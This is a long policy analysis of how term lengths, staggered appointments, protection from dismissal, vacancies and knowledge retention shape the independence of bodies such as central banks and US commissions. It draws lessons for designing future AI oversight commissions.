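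Danske Bank's *ECB's Game of Musical Chairs* (2026) reported in September that three of the six seats on the ECB's Executive Board would change hands between May and December 2027 at the latest. An even schedule would open at most one seat in that time. Early departures then pushed the dates closer together. Schnabel will leave on 3 January 2027, Lagarde on 7 February and Lane, on schedule, on 31 May, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Council seeks Hernández de Cos as ECB president* (2026). The vice-president's term ended in May 2026, and Kounis's *The changing of the guard at the ECB* counted Boris Vujčić, the governor of Croatia's central bank, among that year's changes. Four of the six seats will therefore have changed hands in about 12 months.

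Governments negotiated the three 2027 ECB vacancies together, in what The Irish Times' *European capitals in talks over who will succeed Christine Lagarde at ECB* (2026) called a "grand package". On 26 November 2026, euro-area leaders agreed on Spain's Pablo Hernández de Cos for president, and on France's Laurence Boone and Germany's Markus Brunnermeier for the other two seats. Xinhua's *Eurozone countries agree to nominate Spain's Hernandez de Cos* (2026) reported that formal appointment was due in December.

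Filling several posts as a package makes it easier for leaders to balance nationalities and outlooks, and President Macron praised the three as a balanced team. But the leaders who happened to be in office that week chose half the board for eight years, and they also chose between rival views of monetary policy. Associated Press' *Leaders choose Spain's former central bank head* (2026) described Hernández de Cos as having a reputation for favouring lower interest rates, and his main rival, Klaas Knot, as favouring higher ones. Lagarde's early exit helped to determine which leaders made that choice, and The Irish Times' *Christine Lagarde to leave ECB before the end of her eight-year term* (2026) reported that this was its purpose.

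If the three successors take over as the seats open and serve full terms, those terms will end within about five months of one another in 2035, and governments could negotiate another package. The 21 national governors on the European Central Bank's rate-setting council limit the damage, because their terms run separately. A five-member AI commission without such colleagues would have a new majority after three seats changed hands.

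### Panels whose terms all end together

Every term on the EU's Scientific Panel ends in mid-2028, and every term on the UN panel ends in February 2029. Because both bodies only advise, capture is a smaller risk than members' knowledge becoming outdated at the same time.

If frontier knowledge halves every two years, as in the earlier rough calculation, a five-member body appointed all at once for five years starts with up-to-date knowledge and no experience of the job. After four years, all its members know the job but have only a quarter of their frontier knowledge left. On a staggered body that replaces one member a year, the newest member always has at least 70 percent of their frontier knowledge, and the most senior has always served for at least four years. Average knowledge and experience over time are the same for both bodies, but the single-cohort body never has both kinds of member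 at the same time.

The UN panel has to issue a report every year. A completely new panel taking office in February 2029 would have to produce one within months, and no member would have worked on one before. The secretary-general recommends a list of 40 names, which the General Assembly then appoints, so a poor list would affect every seat for three years. If three-year terms were staggered, a secretary-general would still fill every seat during five years in office, but would do so through several lists, each affecting only about a third of the panel.

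All 60 experts on the EU panel will face pressure to please the Commission before renewal at the same time, in the spring of 2028. If half the terms ended every two years, no more than 30 would be waiting for a renewal decision at any one time.

Appointing all members of a new body for the same term has some advantages. Nobody knows yet what mix of skills an AI panel needs, and a common end date lets the appointing authority change the panel's size and membership in one step. Selection is also a lot of work, as the UN found with its thousands of candidates, and staggering would mean repeating it every year. A single cohort is therefore defensible for a first term, as long as the second is staggered.

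The UN General Assembly can consider the panel's future at the review in its 2027–28 session, in time to write a staggering rule before the first terms end. In 2029 it could appoint 40 members as before and draw lots to give 13 of them one year, 13 two years and 14 three years. Every later appointment would last three years. It could also reappoint about a third of the founding members that year to preserve some experience.

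The EU could combine staggering with the single four-year term suggested earlier, though the Commission would have to amend its regulation. In 2028 the Commission would appoint 30 experts for two years and 30 for four, and from 2030 it would replace half the panel every two years. Experts who replaced somebody mid-term would serve only the rest of that term, as they do now, so expiry dates wouldn't drift as they have on the European Central Bank's board.

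## Protecting members from dismissal

A president who can dismiss members at will can quickly undo the term lengths and staggering set by law. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democrats on the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Commissioners had staggered seven-year terms, and no party could hold more than three of the five seats. By June 2026 the commission had two members left, neither a Democrat.

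Dismissal shortens long terms the most. Suppose a president appoints a member on the first day in office, and each later election has an even chance of bringing in a president who dismisses everyone. A member with a 14-year term would then serve a little over seven years on average, about half the term, while a member with a five-year term would serve four and a half. The chance of dismissal may be higher than even, since the US presidency changed party at five of the seven elections from 2000 to 2024. Dismissal also defeats the purpose of staggering terms. On a five-seat commission with staggered ten-year terms, a four-year government should fill two seats, but it could fill all five by dismissing the sitting members.

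### What happened to central bank governors

Economists have been comparing legal protection from dismissal with actual time in office for more than thirty years. In 1992 Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti scored the central bank laws of 72 countries, including the rules on dismissal. On a scale from 0 to 1, the dismissal rules scored 0 if the government could dismiss the governor freely and 0.83 if it could do so only for reasons unrelated to policy. The economists also counted how often the governor changed between 1950 and 1989.

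Central banks' practice often differed from the law. Argentina's law gave the central bank governor a four-year term, but by custom governors offered to resign when the government or even the finance minister changed, and the country had almost one new governor a year. In industrial countries, inflation was lower where the law gave the central bank more independence. In developing countries, legal independence made no visible difference to inflation, but inflation was higher where governors changed often.

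That pattern has two explanations. A government that wants to print money may dismiss a governor who objects, or inflation may surge for other reasons and the governor takes the blame. Cukierman and colleagues found signs of both. Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and Jakob de Haan tested the second explanation in 2008 with data on governors in 137 countries from 1970 to 2004. Governors were more likely to lose their posts in years of high inflation and political instability. They concluded that turnover among governors is a poor measure of independence, because it is partly a result of inflation.

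Later work hasn't settled the matter. In 2010 Jeroen Klomp and de Haan used both measures for more than 100 countries and found that independence lowered inflation in only a minority of them. In 2020 Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez used a newer dataset of central bank laws and reported that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in developing countries, especially the more democratic ones.

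The experience of central banks shows that legal protection from dismissal works only if the government faces consequences for breaking it, though it doesn't prove that protected members make better decisions. President Erdoğan of Turkey dismissed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021. The last, Naci Ağbal, was dismissed after four months in the job, two days after raising interest rates. The lira fell sharply when markets reopened. Dismissing an AI commissioner would not set off a market reaction within hours, so the law has to provide more of the consequences.

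### The American rulings of June 2026

In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices held that Congress cannot protect FTC commissioners from dismissal. The president had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and the other Democratic commissioner, saying only that keeping them was inconsistent with the administration's priorities. Slaughter sued because the law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance".

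Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one person, the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss officials who use that power on the president's behalf but have lost the president's trust. He found the same view in the debates of the first Congress in 1789. *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 ruling, had upheld this same protection because the FTC's work was partly legislative and partly judicial. Roberts replied that the FTC is executing the law when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court. The majority overruled the 1935 decision.

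Justice Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, pointed out that the Constitution doesn't mention removal and that Congress and more than a dozen presidents had built the modern government on the 1935 ruling. She also argued that a commission's other safeguards depend on protection from dismissal. A president can evade a party-balance rule by firing the other party's members, and could in theory reduce a commission to its chair.

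The ruling covers only the FTC, but dozens of commissions have similar protections. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes these protections as having "precarious legal footing". The main powers of Sunstein's proposed commission are ones that the majority classed as executive. Congress could still include for-cause removal protection in an AI law, but a court would probably strike it down.

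Staff might also be exposed to dismissal. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted Gillian Metzger, an administrative law scholar at Columbia, who thought the ruling was broad enough to give the president direct control over virtually all federal employees. Jones Day's *SCOTUS* notes that the justices did not decide that question. Until they do, a drafter can't assume that the engineers who test models for a commission would keep their jobs when its members are dismissed.

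Justice Gorsuch agreed with the majority but warned that Congress had given these agencies wide powers in the belief that they were independent, and that the president can now control how they use them. Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to take the powers back, because a president would veto the attempt.

Congress can avoid this trap when it writes a new AI law. It could give the commission narrow powers, or powers that expire after, say, six years unless Congress renews them, so that the president would need Congress's help to keep them. Companies might drag out disputes until the powers expired, though. The law could also state what happens if a court strikes down the protection from dismissal. The Supreme Court usually removes the invalid clause and leaves the agency's powers in place. Cleary Gottlieb's *Humphrey’s Executor Overturned* (2026) predicts that companies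 will argue that older agencies' powers can't survive without the protection. A clause in the new law could settle that argument in advance, for example by leaving the commission with only its power to investigate and report.

### Why the Federal Reserve is different

On the same day, the justices protected Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whose term runs until 2038. In August 2025 a federal housing official had accused her of committing mortgage fraud before she took office. President Trump called online for her resignation and, within a week of the accusation, sent a letter dismissing her. No president had tried to dismiss a governor in the Fed's 111-year history.

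In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court voted five to four to let Cook stay in office while her lawsuit continues. The government argued that courts couldn't review the president's reasons, and that any concern about a governor's integrity was enough. Cook argued that only a short list of failings, such as neglect of duty, could count. The majority rejected all of these arguments. A court must consider how serious the alleged misconduct is, how closely it bears on the job, and whether the president has found someone unfit or just wants a "more congenial" replacement.

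The majority based its decision on procedure. Before dismissing a governor, the president must explain the evidence, give the governor a way to answer and set a deadline for the answer. A written exchange is enough. The president may try again after following these steps, and nobody has yet ruled on whether the accusation is true.

The justices distinguished the Fed from the FTC on historical grounds. The first Congress set up a national bank in 1791 under directors who answered to private shareholders, so the founders had accepted that politicians should not control money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), courts may look for similar founding-era precedents when judging other protections from dismissal. Justice Barrett, dissenting, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings and thought the Fed's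 constitutional status was not at issue in the case. Justice Thomas would have allowed the dismissal for any real reason.

The founders left no precedent for testing AI models, and Congress probably can't get around that by giving the work to the Fed. In a footnote, the majority says its ruling doesn't suggest Congress could give the Fed new regulatory powers remote from monetary policy.

*Cook* is more useful to drafters in countries where protection is lawful, because it shows what the words "for cause" leave out. A law should list the grounds for dismissal, require notice and a hearing, and keep the member in office until a court has ruled. It should also avoid grounds that any government could claim at any time. "Out-of-date expertise," for example, would expose almost every AI commissioner to dismissal after two years, even though it sounds like a sensible ground.

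### Substitutes and what they cost

Congress can still set procedures that give a president less to gain from dismissing members. The Congressional Research Service suggests supermajority voting and quorum rules, which set how many members must be present for a commission to act. Suppose a five-member commission has three members from the president's party and needs four votes for any decision. If the president dismisses the other two, the commission cannot make decisions until the Senate confirms a replacement.

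A quorum requirement restrains a president who wants the commission to act, but it helps one who would rather it did nothing. The National Labor Relations Board, which handles US labour disputes, had no quorum for most of 2025 after President Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox, a board member. For an AI commission, the effect would depend on what companies may do while it lacks a quorum. If they can release a model unless the commission objects, its inability to act suits them. If they need approval first, they will press the president to fill the seats. Requiring approval means that dismissals harm the people with the most influence, but an ordinary vacancy could also delay a useful product for months.

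Senate confirmation limits who can join a commission but does not protect members from dismissal. It works best with a quorum rule, because a president who dismisses enough members to break the quorum then needs the Senate's cooperation to restore it. When the president's party controls the Senate, neither rule achieves much.

Fixed terms are still useful when the president can dismiss members, as long as the Senate has to confirm each term. In 1789 James Madison proposed that the Comptroller of the Treasury serve for a set number of years unless the president dismissed him sooner, with the Senate's consent needed for reappointment. The president would then have to return to the Senate on a known date. This reverses part of the earlier advice on length. A single long term is worth having if members are safe from dismissal, but if they aren't, a term of three or four years with a fresh confirmation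 gives the Senate more influence and takes away little of their independence.

Sunstein's fallback, a public promise by the president, has a rough precedent. In 1973 a Justice Department regulation protected Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating President Nixon, from dismissal except for "extraordinary improprieties". Nixon had Cox fired within five months. The public outcry led the administration to appoint a new prosecutor with stronger guarantees in under two weeks, and the investigation continued. The promise failed to protect Cox but made firing him politically damaging. Few AI commissioners would attract that much attention, and a predecessor's promise wouldn't bind a new president.

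A duty to give reasons protects members a little more firmly, since it can be written into law. US presidents must give Congress 30 days' notice and an explanation before removing an inspector general, an official who investigates waste and abuse inside an agency. President Trump removed more than a dozen in January 2025 without doing so. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate anyone.

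Another way to protect members is to give their body no binding powers. The majority in *Slaughter* left room for bodies that investigate and inform on behalf of Congress. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, already works this way. Only Congress can dismiss its head, who serves a single 15-year term. A similar AI office could test models, hold hearings and publish its findings with secure tenure. It could not give companies orders, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can dismiss may not carry out the laws.

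Even this boundary is unsettled. The dissenters in *Slaughter* listed the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents, among the agencies that may lose their independence. President Trump also tried to remove the Register of Copyrights, who works inside the Library of Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service, she remains in office while she challenges the removal.

Private bodies can adopt whatever dismissal rule they like, because they exercise none of the president's power. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a contract that would put a supervisor inside each laboratory who could halt certain actions and whom the company could not dismiss. They judge a supervisor's independence by asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension. They admit that a contract binds only the companies that sign it, and that a company facing a costly order could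 withdraw or move the work abroad, so they treat the contract as a first stage until there is a law. In the United States, though, a law that gave such supervisors binding power would probably have to put a government agency above them, and the president would control that agency. An American AI overseer will therefore struggle to have both secure members and legal force.

### Where the law allows protection

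European Union treaties protect central bankers from dismissal more strongly than the Federal Reserve Act does. National central bank governors must have terms of at least five years, and a government may dismiss one only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the job. The governor can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice. Only the court can remove a member of the European Central Bank's own board, at the request of the bank's governing council or the board itself.

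Latvia tested these rules in 2018, when its anti-corruption office suspended the central bank governor, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, on suspicion of taking bribes. The European Court of Justice annulled the suspension a year later because Latvia hadn't given it enough evidence of misconduct, and Rimšēvičs served out his term. In December 2023 a Latvian court convicted him of bribery. Strong protection will sometimes keep the wrong person in office, though the Latvian government could have reduced that risk by giving the judges its evidence.

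Governments can also remove an official by abolishing the office. Hungary replaced its data protection commissioner's office with a new authority in 2012, more than two years before the commissioner's term was due to end. The Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that this broke EU law, because the threat of early termination could make a regulator obey the government. A law protecting AI commissioners should therefore guarantee that they keep their seats, or serve out their terms elsewhere, if the government reorganises the body.

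The EU's Scientific Panel on AI has much weaker protection. The grounds for dismissal are narrow, but the independence rules, which the AI Office enforces, cover more than working for a developer. A European Commission regulation requires experts to declare any interest that others might reasonably see as compromising, including relevant circumstances of close family members, and to update the declaration when anything changes. Missing an update is grounds for dismissal. The AI Office therefore judges the declarations of experts who may send it unwelcome alerts. An undeclared family interest could serve as a pretext for dismissal, much as Cook's mortgage papers might have.

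The regulation includes no procedure for contesting a dismissal. General EU law gives people a right to a hearing before an EU body takes a decision against them, so an expert would have some defence. Adding the steps from *Cook* (a written charge, the evidence and a deadline for reply) would take the Commission very little effort.

### The case for dismissal at will

Protecting members from dismissal takes power away from people whom voters can remove. In the *Slaughter* majority's view, when one president is responsible for every agency, the public knows whom to blame. Roberts also doubted that independent agencies are free of politics, because Congress controls their budgets and agencies that escape the president's control tend to come under Congress's influence. He cited a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, one of the three dissenters, in support. The Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian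 law firm, is blunter. In *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, Caruso (2026) describes protected commissioners as setting policy, prosecuting companies and judging disputes "with no meaningful check on their power".

Gorsuch retold the story of William Humphrey, the commissioner whose dismissal led to the 1935 case. Humphrey was a former congressman who got the job in 1925 after losing a Senate race. He had close ties to timber companies in the north-west, which had suffered bad publicity from an FTC investigation. When President Roosevelt dismissed him, a law meant to protect neutral experts protected him. An AI commission could easily end up with a member who has similar ties to the industry it oversees. A rule allowing removal only for cause would keep that person in place, since friendliness to an industry is rarely misconduct.

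The argument for dismissal at will is stronger for AI because, without an agreed goal, commissioners would be deciding how much risk the public should bear, which is as much a political question as a technical one. Dismissal at will also ends entrenchment faster than any other rule. A new president could use the first day in office to replace founding members who had misjudged the technology, while a staggered ten-year schedule might take six years to produce a new majority.

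However, presidents are only weakly accountable for any single decision. Voters choose a president every four years on dozens of issues, and a second-term president cannot run again. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that governments also have their own interests, because they depend on AI companies for their operations. The dissenters in *Slaughter* feared that presidents would use agencies to punish enemies and do favours for allies. An AI commission that can hold back one company's model and approve a rival's would be an attractive tool for that.

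The two sides are mostly worried about different decisions. Elected politicians have a good claim to decide how much risk to accept, and a government that wins an election on that question should be able to change the policy. Politicians have a much weaker claim to decide whether a particular model passed its test or whether a company should pay a fine. A drafter can let people the government can replace set the general rules and have members it can't replace decide individual cases.

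In the United States, the second group would need to resemble a court. The majority in *Slaughter* left open whether Congress may protect the judges of specialised tribunals from dismissal, such as those of the Tax Court, who serve 15-year terms. An AI tribunal might qualify for such protection, although the dissenters noted that, under the majority's own reasoning, such bodies exercise executive power when they decide cases. A European drafter could make the same division by ordinary legislation, using the central bank rules as a model.

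## Early departures and empty seats

Rules against dismissal don't stop members from leaving by choice. Members of the main US commissions have typically left after four or five years, regardless of the length of their legal terms.

For *Disappearing Commissioners* (2024), Feinstein and Zaring collected the dates of service of 684 people who had left eleven federal commissions by early 2022. The records go back to each commission's founding, which was in 1914 for the Federal Reserve Board. The table gives their figures for eight of the eleven.

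| Commission | Term in law | Average service | Median service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve Board | 14 years | 6.6 years | 5 years |
| Federal Trade Commission | 7 years | 5.4 years | 4 years |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission | 7 years | 5.6 years | 5 years |
| Federal Election Commission | 6 years | 7.7 years | 5 years |
| Federal Communications Commission | 5 years | 5.9 years | 5 years |
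| Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its predecessor | 5 years | 4.5 years | 4 years |
| National Labor Relations Board | 5 years | 4.5 years | 4 years |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 5 years | 4.1 years | 4 years |

The median length of service is between four and five years on all eleven commissions. The Fed's legal term is nearly three times as long as the SEC's, yet its median governor served only one year longer. Doubling a five-year term might therefore add very little to the time members serve.

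Short service doesn't always mean that someone left early, because many members take over a seat partway through a term and leave when it ends. The Fed's average also includes governors appointed before 1935, when the term was ten and then twelve years. Reappointments and holdovers raise some of the averages, which is how the average member of the Federal Election Commission served longer than the six-year term.

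### Why ordinary members leave sooner than they did

Members other than the chair who joined in the 1980s served 6.0 years on average. The average fell to 5.1 years for those who joined in the 1990s, 4.8 in the 2000s and 3.9 in the 2010s. Chairs, by contrast, averaged about five and a half years in both 1980–1999 and 2000–2019.

The last of these figures exaggerates the fall because Feinstein and Zaring left out everyone still in office in early 2022. They excluded Lael Brainard, who had been on the Fed's board since 2014, but counted Jeremy Stein, who joined in 2012 and left after two years. This affects the earlier decades much less, and they also show a decline. But the year in which a member joined accounts for only about 2 percent of the variation in how long ordinary members served, so it is a poor guide to how long any one person will stay.

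Feinstein and Zaring suspect that a commissioner's job has become less rewarding. Since the 1950s, chairs of most commissions have controlled the staff, the budget and which matters come to a vote. One chair of the Federal Communications Commission barred career officials from talking to other commissioners without permission. Commissions also moved from deciding cases, where every member hears the arguments, to writing rules, where staff who answer to the chair do most of the drafting. Between 1980 and 2016, commissions formally delegated powers 600 times, mostly to civil servants. Members on the losing side of a party-line vote have even less to do.

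Higher pay elsewhere is the other explanation. SEC commissioners have the shortest average service, and securities lawyers can earn a great deal in private practice. At the Fed, better-paid jobs exist within the system itself. Conti-Brown (2020), in *Restoring the Promise of Federal Reserve Governance*, calculates that a board member's 1914 salary was worth $312,000 in 2019 dollars, while a governor in 2019 earned just under $200,000. The presidents of the regional Reserve Banks, whom the governors supervise, averaged more than $406,000. In 1930 the head of the board resigned to run the Boston Reserve Bank, telling President Hoover that he needed a better-paid job.

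Nobody has tested which explanation matters most. Chairs' length of service has held steady, which suggests that ordinary members leave early because they lack power, since a former chair can presumably earn at least as much outside as a former ordinary member. However, Feinstein and Zaring count people as chairs if they held the post when they left, which favours those who stayed long enough to get it. The timing doesn't fit neatly either, because chairs gained much of their power in the 1950s and early 1960s, while length of service fell at the Federal Trade Commission from the 1930s and at the energy regulator only from the 2000s.

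Both explanations would apply strongly to AI oversight. AI companies can offer technical experts far more than a public salary, and an expert who finds that the chair's staff have settled everything before the vote has little reason to refuse an offer.

### The turnover share in practice

If Federal Reserve governors served their full 14-year terms, a four-year government would fill 29 percent of the board's seats, or two of seven. If they serve 6.6 years, it fills 4/6.6, or about 61 percent, which is a little over four seats. President Trump, in his first term, and President Biden each appointed four new governors.

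This calculation assumes that departures are evenly spaced, successors arrive at once and no seat changes hands twice under the same government. If each change left a seat empty for a year, the share would be 53 percent. If members were equally likely to leave in any month, some seats would turn over twice and others not at all. The government would then fill about 45 percent of the seats at least once, and would have roughly a two-in-five chance of filling a majority. All these shares are well above the 29 percent in the statute.

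The same thing would happen to the five-seat AI commission with ten-year terms. A four-year government should get only two appointments, but if members stayed five years, as the median Fed governor did, it would make four.

Early departures harm independence more than expertise, as Katz and Miran argue about the Fed. Feinstein and Zaring worry that members leave before they have learned the job, and that they favour quick enforcement cases over rules they won't be there to finish. The second worry seems right for AI. The first seems weaker, because the earlier calculation put the best length of service for a committee at four to five years if members get no training, and members of US commissions already serve about that long.

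### Resigning while an ally is in office

François Villeroy de Galhau, the governor of France's central bank, announced in February 2026 that he would leave in June. His term ran until October 2027, and France was due to elect a president in April of that year, with the far right ahead in the polls. Leaving early meant President Macron would choose his successor.

A source told Reuters that the timing of Villeroy's departure was meant to ensure continuity and avoid alarming the markets (BusinessWorld, 2026). Villeroy denied this in Les Echos' *The Banque de France has been the greatest mission of my life* (2026), saying that a charity for vulnerable young people had approached him the previous autumn and that he would have refused any request to go. The charity post is unpaid. Nobody can prove his motive, and a rule that depended on proving it would be useless.

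Macron nominated Emmanuel Moulin, who had been his chief of staff until that month. The finance committees of both houses of parliament voted 58 to 52 against Moulin, but he got the job because a veto takes three-fifths of the votes, which was 66, as Sorrentino (2026) explains in *Banque de France, a painful OK for the appointment of Emmanuel Moulin*.

Because Villeroy left 17 months early, Macron chose the new governor, who has a six-year term. If the governor serves all of it, he will leave in June 2032, just after that year's presidential election. The president elected in 2027 would have chosen a governor within months of taking office, but may now complete a five-year term without choosing one.

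OMFIF's *Key French role in manoeuvrings over top ECB job* (2026) treats this departure and Christine Lagarde's early exit from the European Central Bank as parts of one French plan. But Lagarde said she wanted to be free to speak about matters other than monetary policy, according to ABC News' *European Central Bank head resigns, allowing EU leaders to choose successor* (2026).

American commissioners also seem to time their departures. Feinstein and Zaring cite research by Neal Devins and David Lewis, who found that after the presidency changed hands, commissioners from the new president's party left an average of 11 months before their terms ended. Those from the other party left only four and a half months early, apparently to delay the president's party gaining a majority.

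The most effective answer is the unexpired-term rule. Under it, Moulin would have served until October 2027, and the next president would then have made the next appointment. But a 17-month job is hard to fill. Feinstein and Zaring suggest that senators could announce that they won't confirm a successor until the original term has run out. That would also make a timed resignation pointless, but it would leave the seat empty. Their milder proposal is to ask nominees to promise under oath that they will stay, which is easy to do, though nobody can enforce the promise.

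### Empty seats and lost quorums

In 2008 the Democratic majority in the US Senate confirmed one of President Bush's three nominees to the Fed and let the other two wait, apparently to save the seats for the next president. Republicans later blocked Peter Diamond, an economist whom President Obama nominated three times and who won a Nobel Prize while he waited. One objection to him relied on a neglected rule that governors must come from different regions, which shows drafters that added qualifications can give opponents grounds to block a nominee. Between 1981 and 2014, about 30 percent of nominations to independent commissions failed, compared with 19 percent for cabinet posts, according to figures that Feinstein and Zaring cite.

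Empty seats give more power to whoever is left. Congress designed the Fed's rate-setting committee so that seven governors would outnumber the five regional bank presidents who vote at any one time. Conti-Brown found that under Obama the governors had a majority less than 30 percent of the time. On an AI commission, the chair and the staff would probably gain the most power from empty seats.

A commission with too many empty seats can't act. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears disputes between federal employees and their agencies, has three seats. It lost its quorum in March 2025 after one member retired and President Trump removed another (Bednar, *Commission Quorums*, 2026). The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, at one point counted at least eight agencies without a quorum, including those responsible for product safety, credit unions and discrimination at work. The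 labour board was working again by April 2026 (Butler Snow, 2026). In October, a few weeks before the midterm elections, the Federal Election Commission had only two of its six members and couldn't enforce campaign finance law (CBS News, *Weeks before Election Day*, 2026).

The Election Assistance Commission is the closest of these to an AI overseer, because it sets guidelines for voting machines and certifies them. It has four seats and needs three votes to act. One commissioner resigned in April 2026, and the other three were gone by early July. The White House justified its actions by citing the previous week's *Slaughter* ruling, according to Just Security. The Congressional Research Service's *Commission Without Commissioners* notes that this was the third time the agency had lost its quorum. During an earlier gap, from December 2010 to January 2015, the commission couldn't adopt new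 guidelines, so the 2005 version stayed in force. An AI commission that lost its quorum for as long would still be applying tests it wrote for systems four years older.

Ordinary delays in filling seats can cause the same trouble without any dismissals. Suppose members of a five-seat commission serve four years on average, each replacement takes a year, and seats fall empty independently of one another. Each seat is then empty a fifth of the time. A commission that needs three members to act will be unable to act about 6 percent of the time, and one that needs four will be unable to act about 26 percent of the time. If replacements take two years, those figures become 21 and 54 percent. The four-vote rule, meant to discourage dismissals, can therefore often leave the commission unable to act even under a president who dismisses nobody.

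Lowering the quorum creates a different danger. If a law based the quorum only on sitting members, a president could dismiss everyone but one ally, who would then be the whole commission. Bloomberg Law's *Litigators Urged to Challenge Potentially Inquorate Agencies* reports that in a survey of 76 federal agencies, most of the quorums Congress had set in law required a majority of all seats, including empty ones. For an AI commission with five seats, a quorum of three is a sensible minimum.

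### Holdovers and acting members

A holdover rule keeps a seat filled by letting a member stay after their term ends while politicians argue over a successor. Without a time limit, however, holding over can take the place of a new appointment. Ellen Weintraub's term on the Federal Election Commission ended in April 2007, but no successor took office, and she stayed until President Trump removed her in February 2025.

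A government that likes a member in holdover can keep that member without a confirmation fight by nominating nobody, and a legislature can keep a member it likes by blocking each nominee. But members in holdover no longer have a fixed term to protect them. The government could replace a member within weeks of one unwelcome vote, so someone in a long holdover can be removed almost at will.

Acting officials are even more exposed, because the government can usually choose them without the legislature's approval and replace them at any time. US law generally doesn't allow acting members on independent commissions, though a president can name a sitting member as acting chair. Agencies with a single head have no such protection. In February 2025 President Trump put Russell Vought, who was also running the White House budget office, in charge of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. An AI law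 that allows acting members should limit them to a few months and require that they come from the body's senior staff, who at least know the work.

### Ways to keep seats filled

Feinstein and Zaring propose pay that rises with service, part of which members would lose by leaving early. For example, a commissioner on $200,000 a year could earn another $50,000 annually, with the full $250,000 payable only at the end of a five-year term. That might keep a lawyer or an academic in the seat, but an AI company could match it with a signing bonus. Deferred pay may also keep people who have lost interest in the work. If the government can dismiss members at will, it could threaten to take the money away, so the law should pay a proportionate share to anyone who loses the seat without having committed misconduct.

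Giving ordinary members more to do is a less expensive way to keep them. The law could put individual members in charge of particular divisions, as the Fed does with its vice chair for supervision, and let any two of five members force a vote on a proposal. Feinstein and Zaring compare the two-member rule to the Supreme Court's practice of hearing a case if four of the nine justices agree. One objection is inefficiency. In 1949 an official commission on government organisation judged that it was inefficient for several people to run an agency together, and its advice led to today's strong chairs. Another is that companies would learn which commissioner to lobby. Shared control of the agenda still seems worth having, because the experts an AI commission most needs to keep have the least patience for a ceremonial vote.

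A holdover with a time limit is a reasonable compromise. Members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission may stay for up to a year after their terms expire. A successor's term runs from the day the previous one ended, so a delay shortens the new term without shifting the schedule. However, opponents can wait out the year. The rule also helps only when a term expires, and the service figures suggest that many seats open for other reasons.

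When a member of the EU's Scientific Panel leaves early, the European Commission can usually fill the seat from a reserve list instead of holding a new competition. Candidates declare their interests before joining the list, which lasts for the panel's two-year term. When the Commission chooses a replacement, it must try to preserve the panel's mix of expertise and nationalities.

The Commission still chooses which reserve fills an empty seat. A stricter version would rank the reserves in advance, so that a member could not influence the choice of successor by resigning under a friendly government. Ranking gives more influence to whoever draws up the list, so for a commission with binding powers the legislature should approve the reserves along with the members. The legislature would also have to update the list every year or two, since reserves change jobs and some will have gone to work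 for AI companies.

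## Keeping knowledge when members leave

A reserve list can fill an empty seat within weeks, but the new member won't know why the commission refused a developer's request two years earlier. The commission has to keep the departing member's knowledge in files, software or the memories of colleagues and staff. Economists call an organisation's loss of knowledge *organisational forgetting*, and they have measured it mostly in factories.

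### How fast organisations forget

The measurements start from the learning curve. The more ships or aircraft a firm has built, the less labour each new one usually takes. Economists write the labour needed for the next unit as

*A* × *K*^(−*b*)

where *K* is the firm's stock of experience, *b* is how strongly experience saves labour, and *A* sets the starting level. If firms never forgot, *K* would simply be the number of units built so far. To allow for forgetting, researchers assume that only a fraction *λ* of the stock survives each month and then add the month's output. They look for the value of *λ* that best fits the firm's records.

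In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple estimated *λ*, the share of experience kept from one month to the next, at about 0.75 for the American shipyards that built Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships of the Second World War. At that rate, a yard that stopped building would have 3 percent of its experience left after a year. Even a busy yard could never hold more than about four months' worth of output as experience, because by then it would be losing as much each month as it gained.

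Lanier Benkard estimated in 2000 that Lockheed lost about 39 percent of its experience a year while building the L-1011 airliner. In *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, Argote and two colleagues studied 36 pizza stores in south-western Pennsylvania over a year and a half and estimated that a store lost about half of its knowledge within a month.

Later research has sharply lowered the estimates of forgetting in factories. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used original records in the US National Archives to account for changes in the mix of ships each yard built. The estimated rate of forgetting was much smaller and may have been zero. Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, describes a similar study of aircraft by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked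 on costs at the manufacturer McDonnell Douglas and knew that parts shortages, strikes and airlines' demands for parts from unfinished planes can also accompany changes in output. Once the three economists included these problems in their model, forgetting explained little of the rise in costs. Costs also returned to normal soon after strikes, during which supervisors and managers had stayed at work.

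Oversight is more like the work of a professional firm than like building ships, and the one measurement from such a firm is reassuring. *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* found virtually no loss of knowledge in seven years of projects at an architectural engineering firm, which also learned faster as it gained experience. But this was a single company with a steady flow of projects. An AI overseer might go years between serious accidents, and nobody has measured how well an organisation retains knowledge of a task it rarely performs.

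The example of the supervisors who stayed at work through the strikes suggests that an AI body should protect its testing team. The body can probably survive losing several members in one year if the people who run the tests stay. Without them, even a full set of experienced members may be unable to tell whether this year's results are comparable with last year's.

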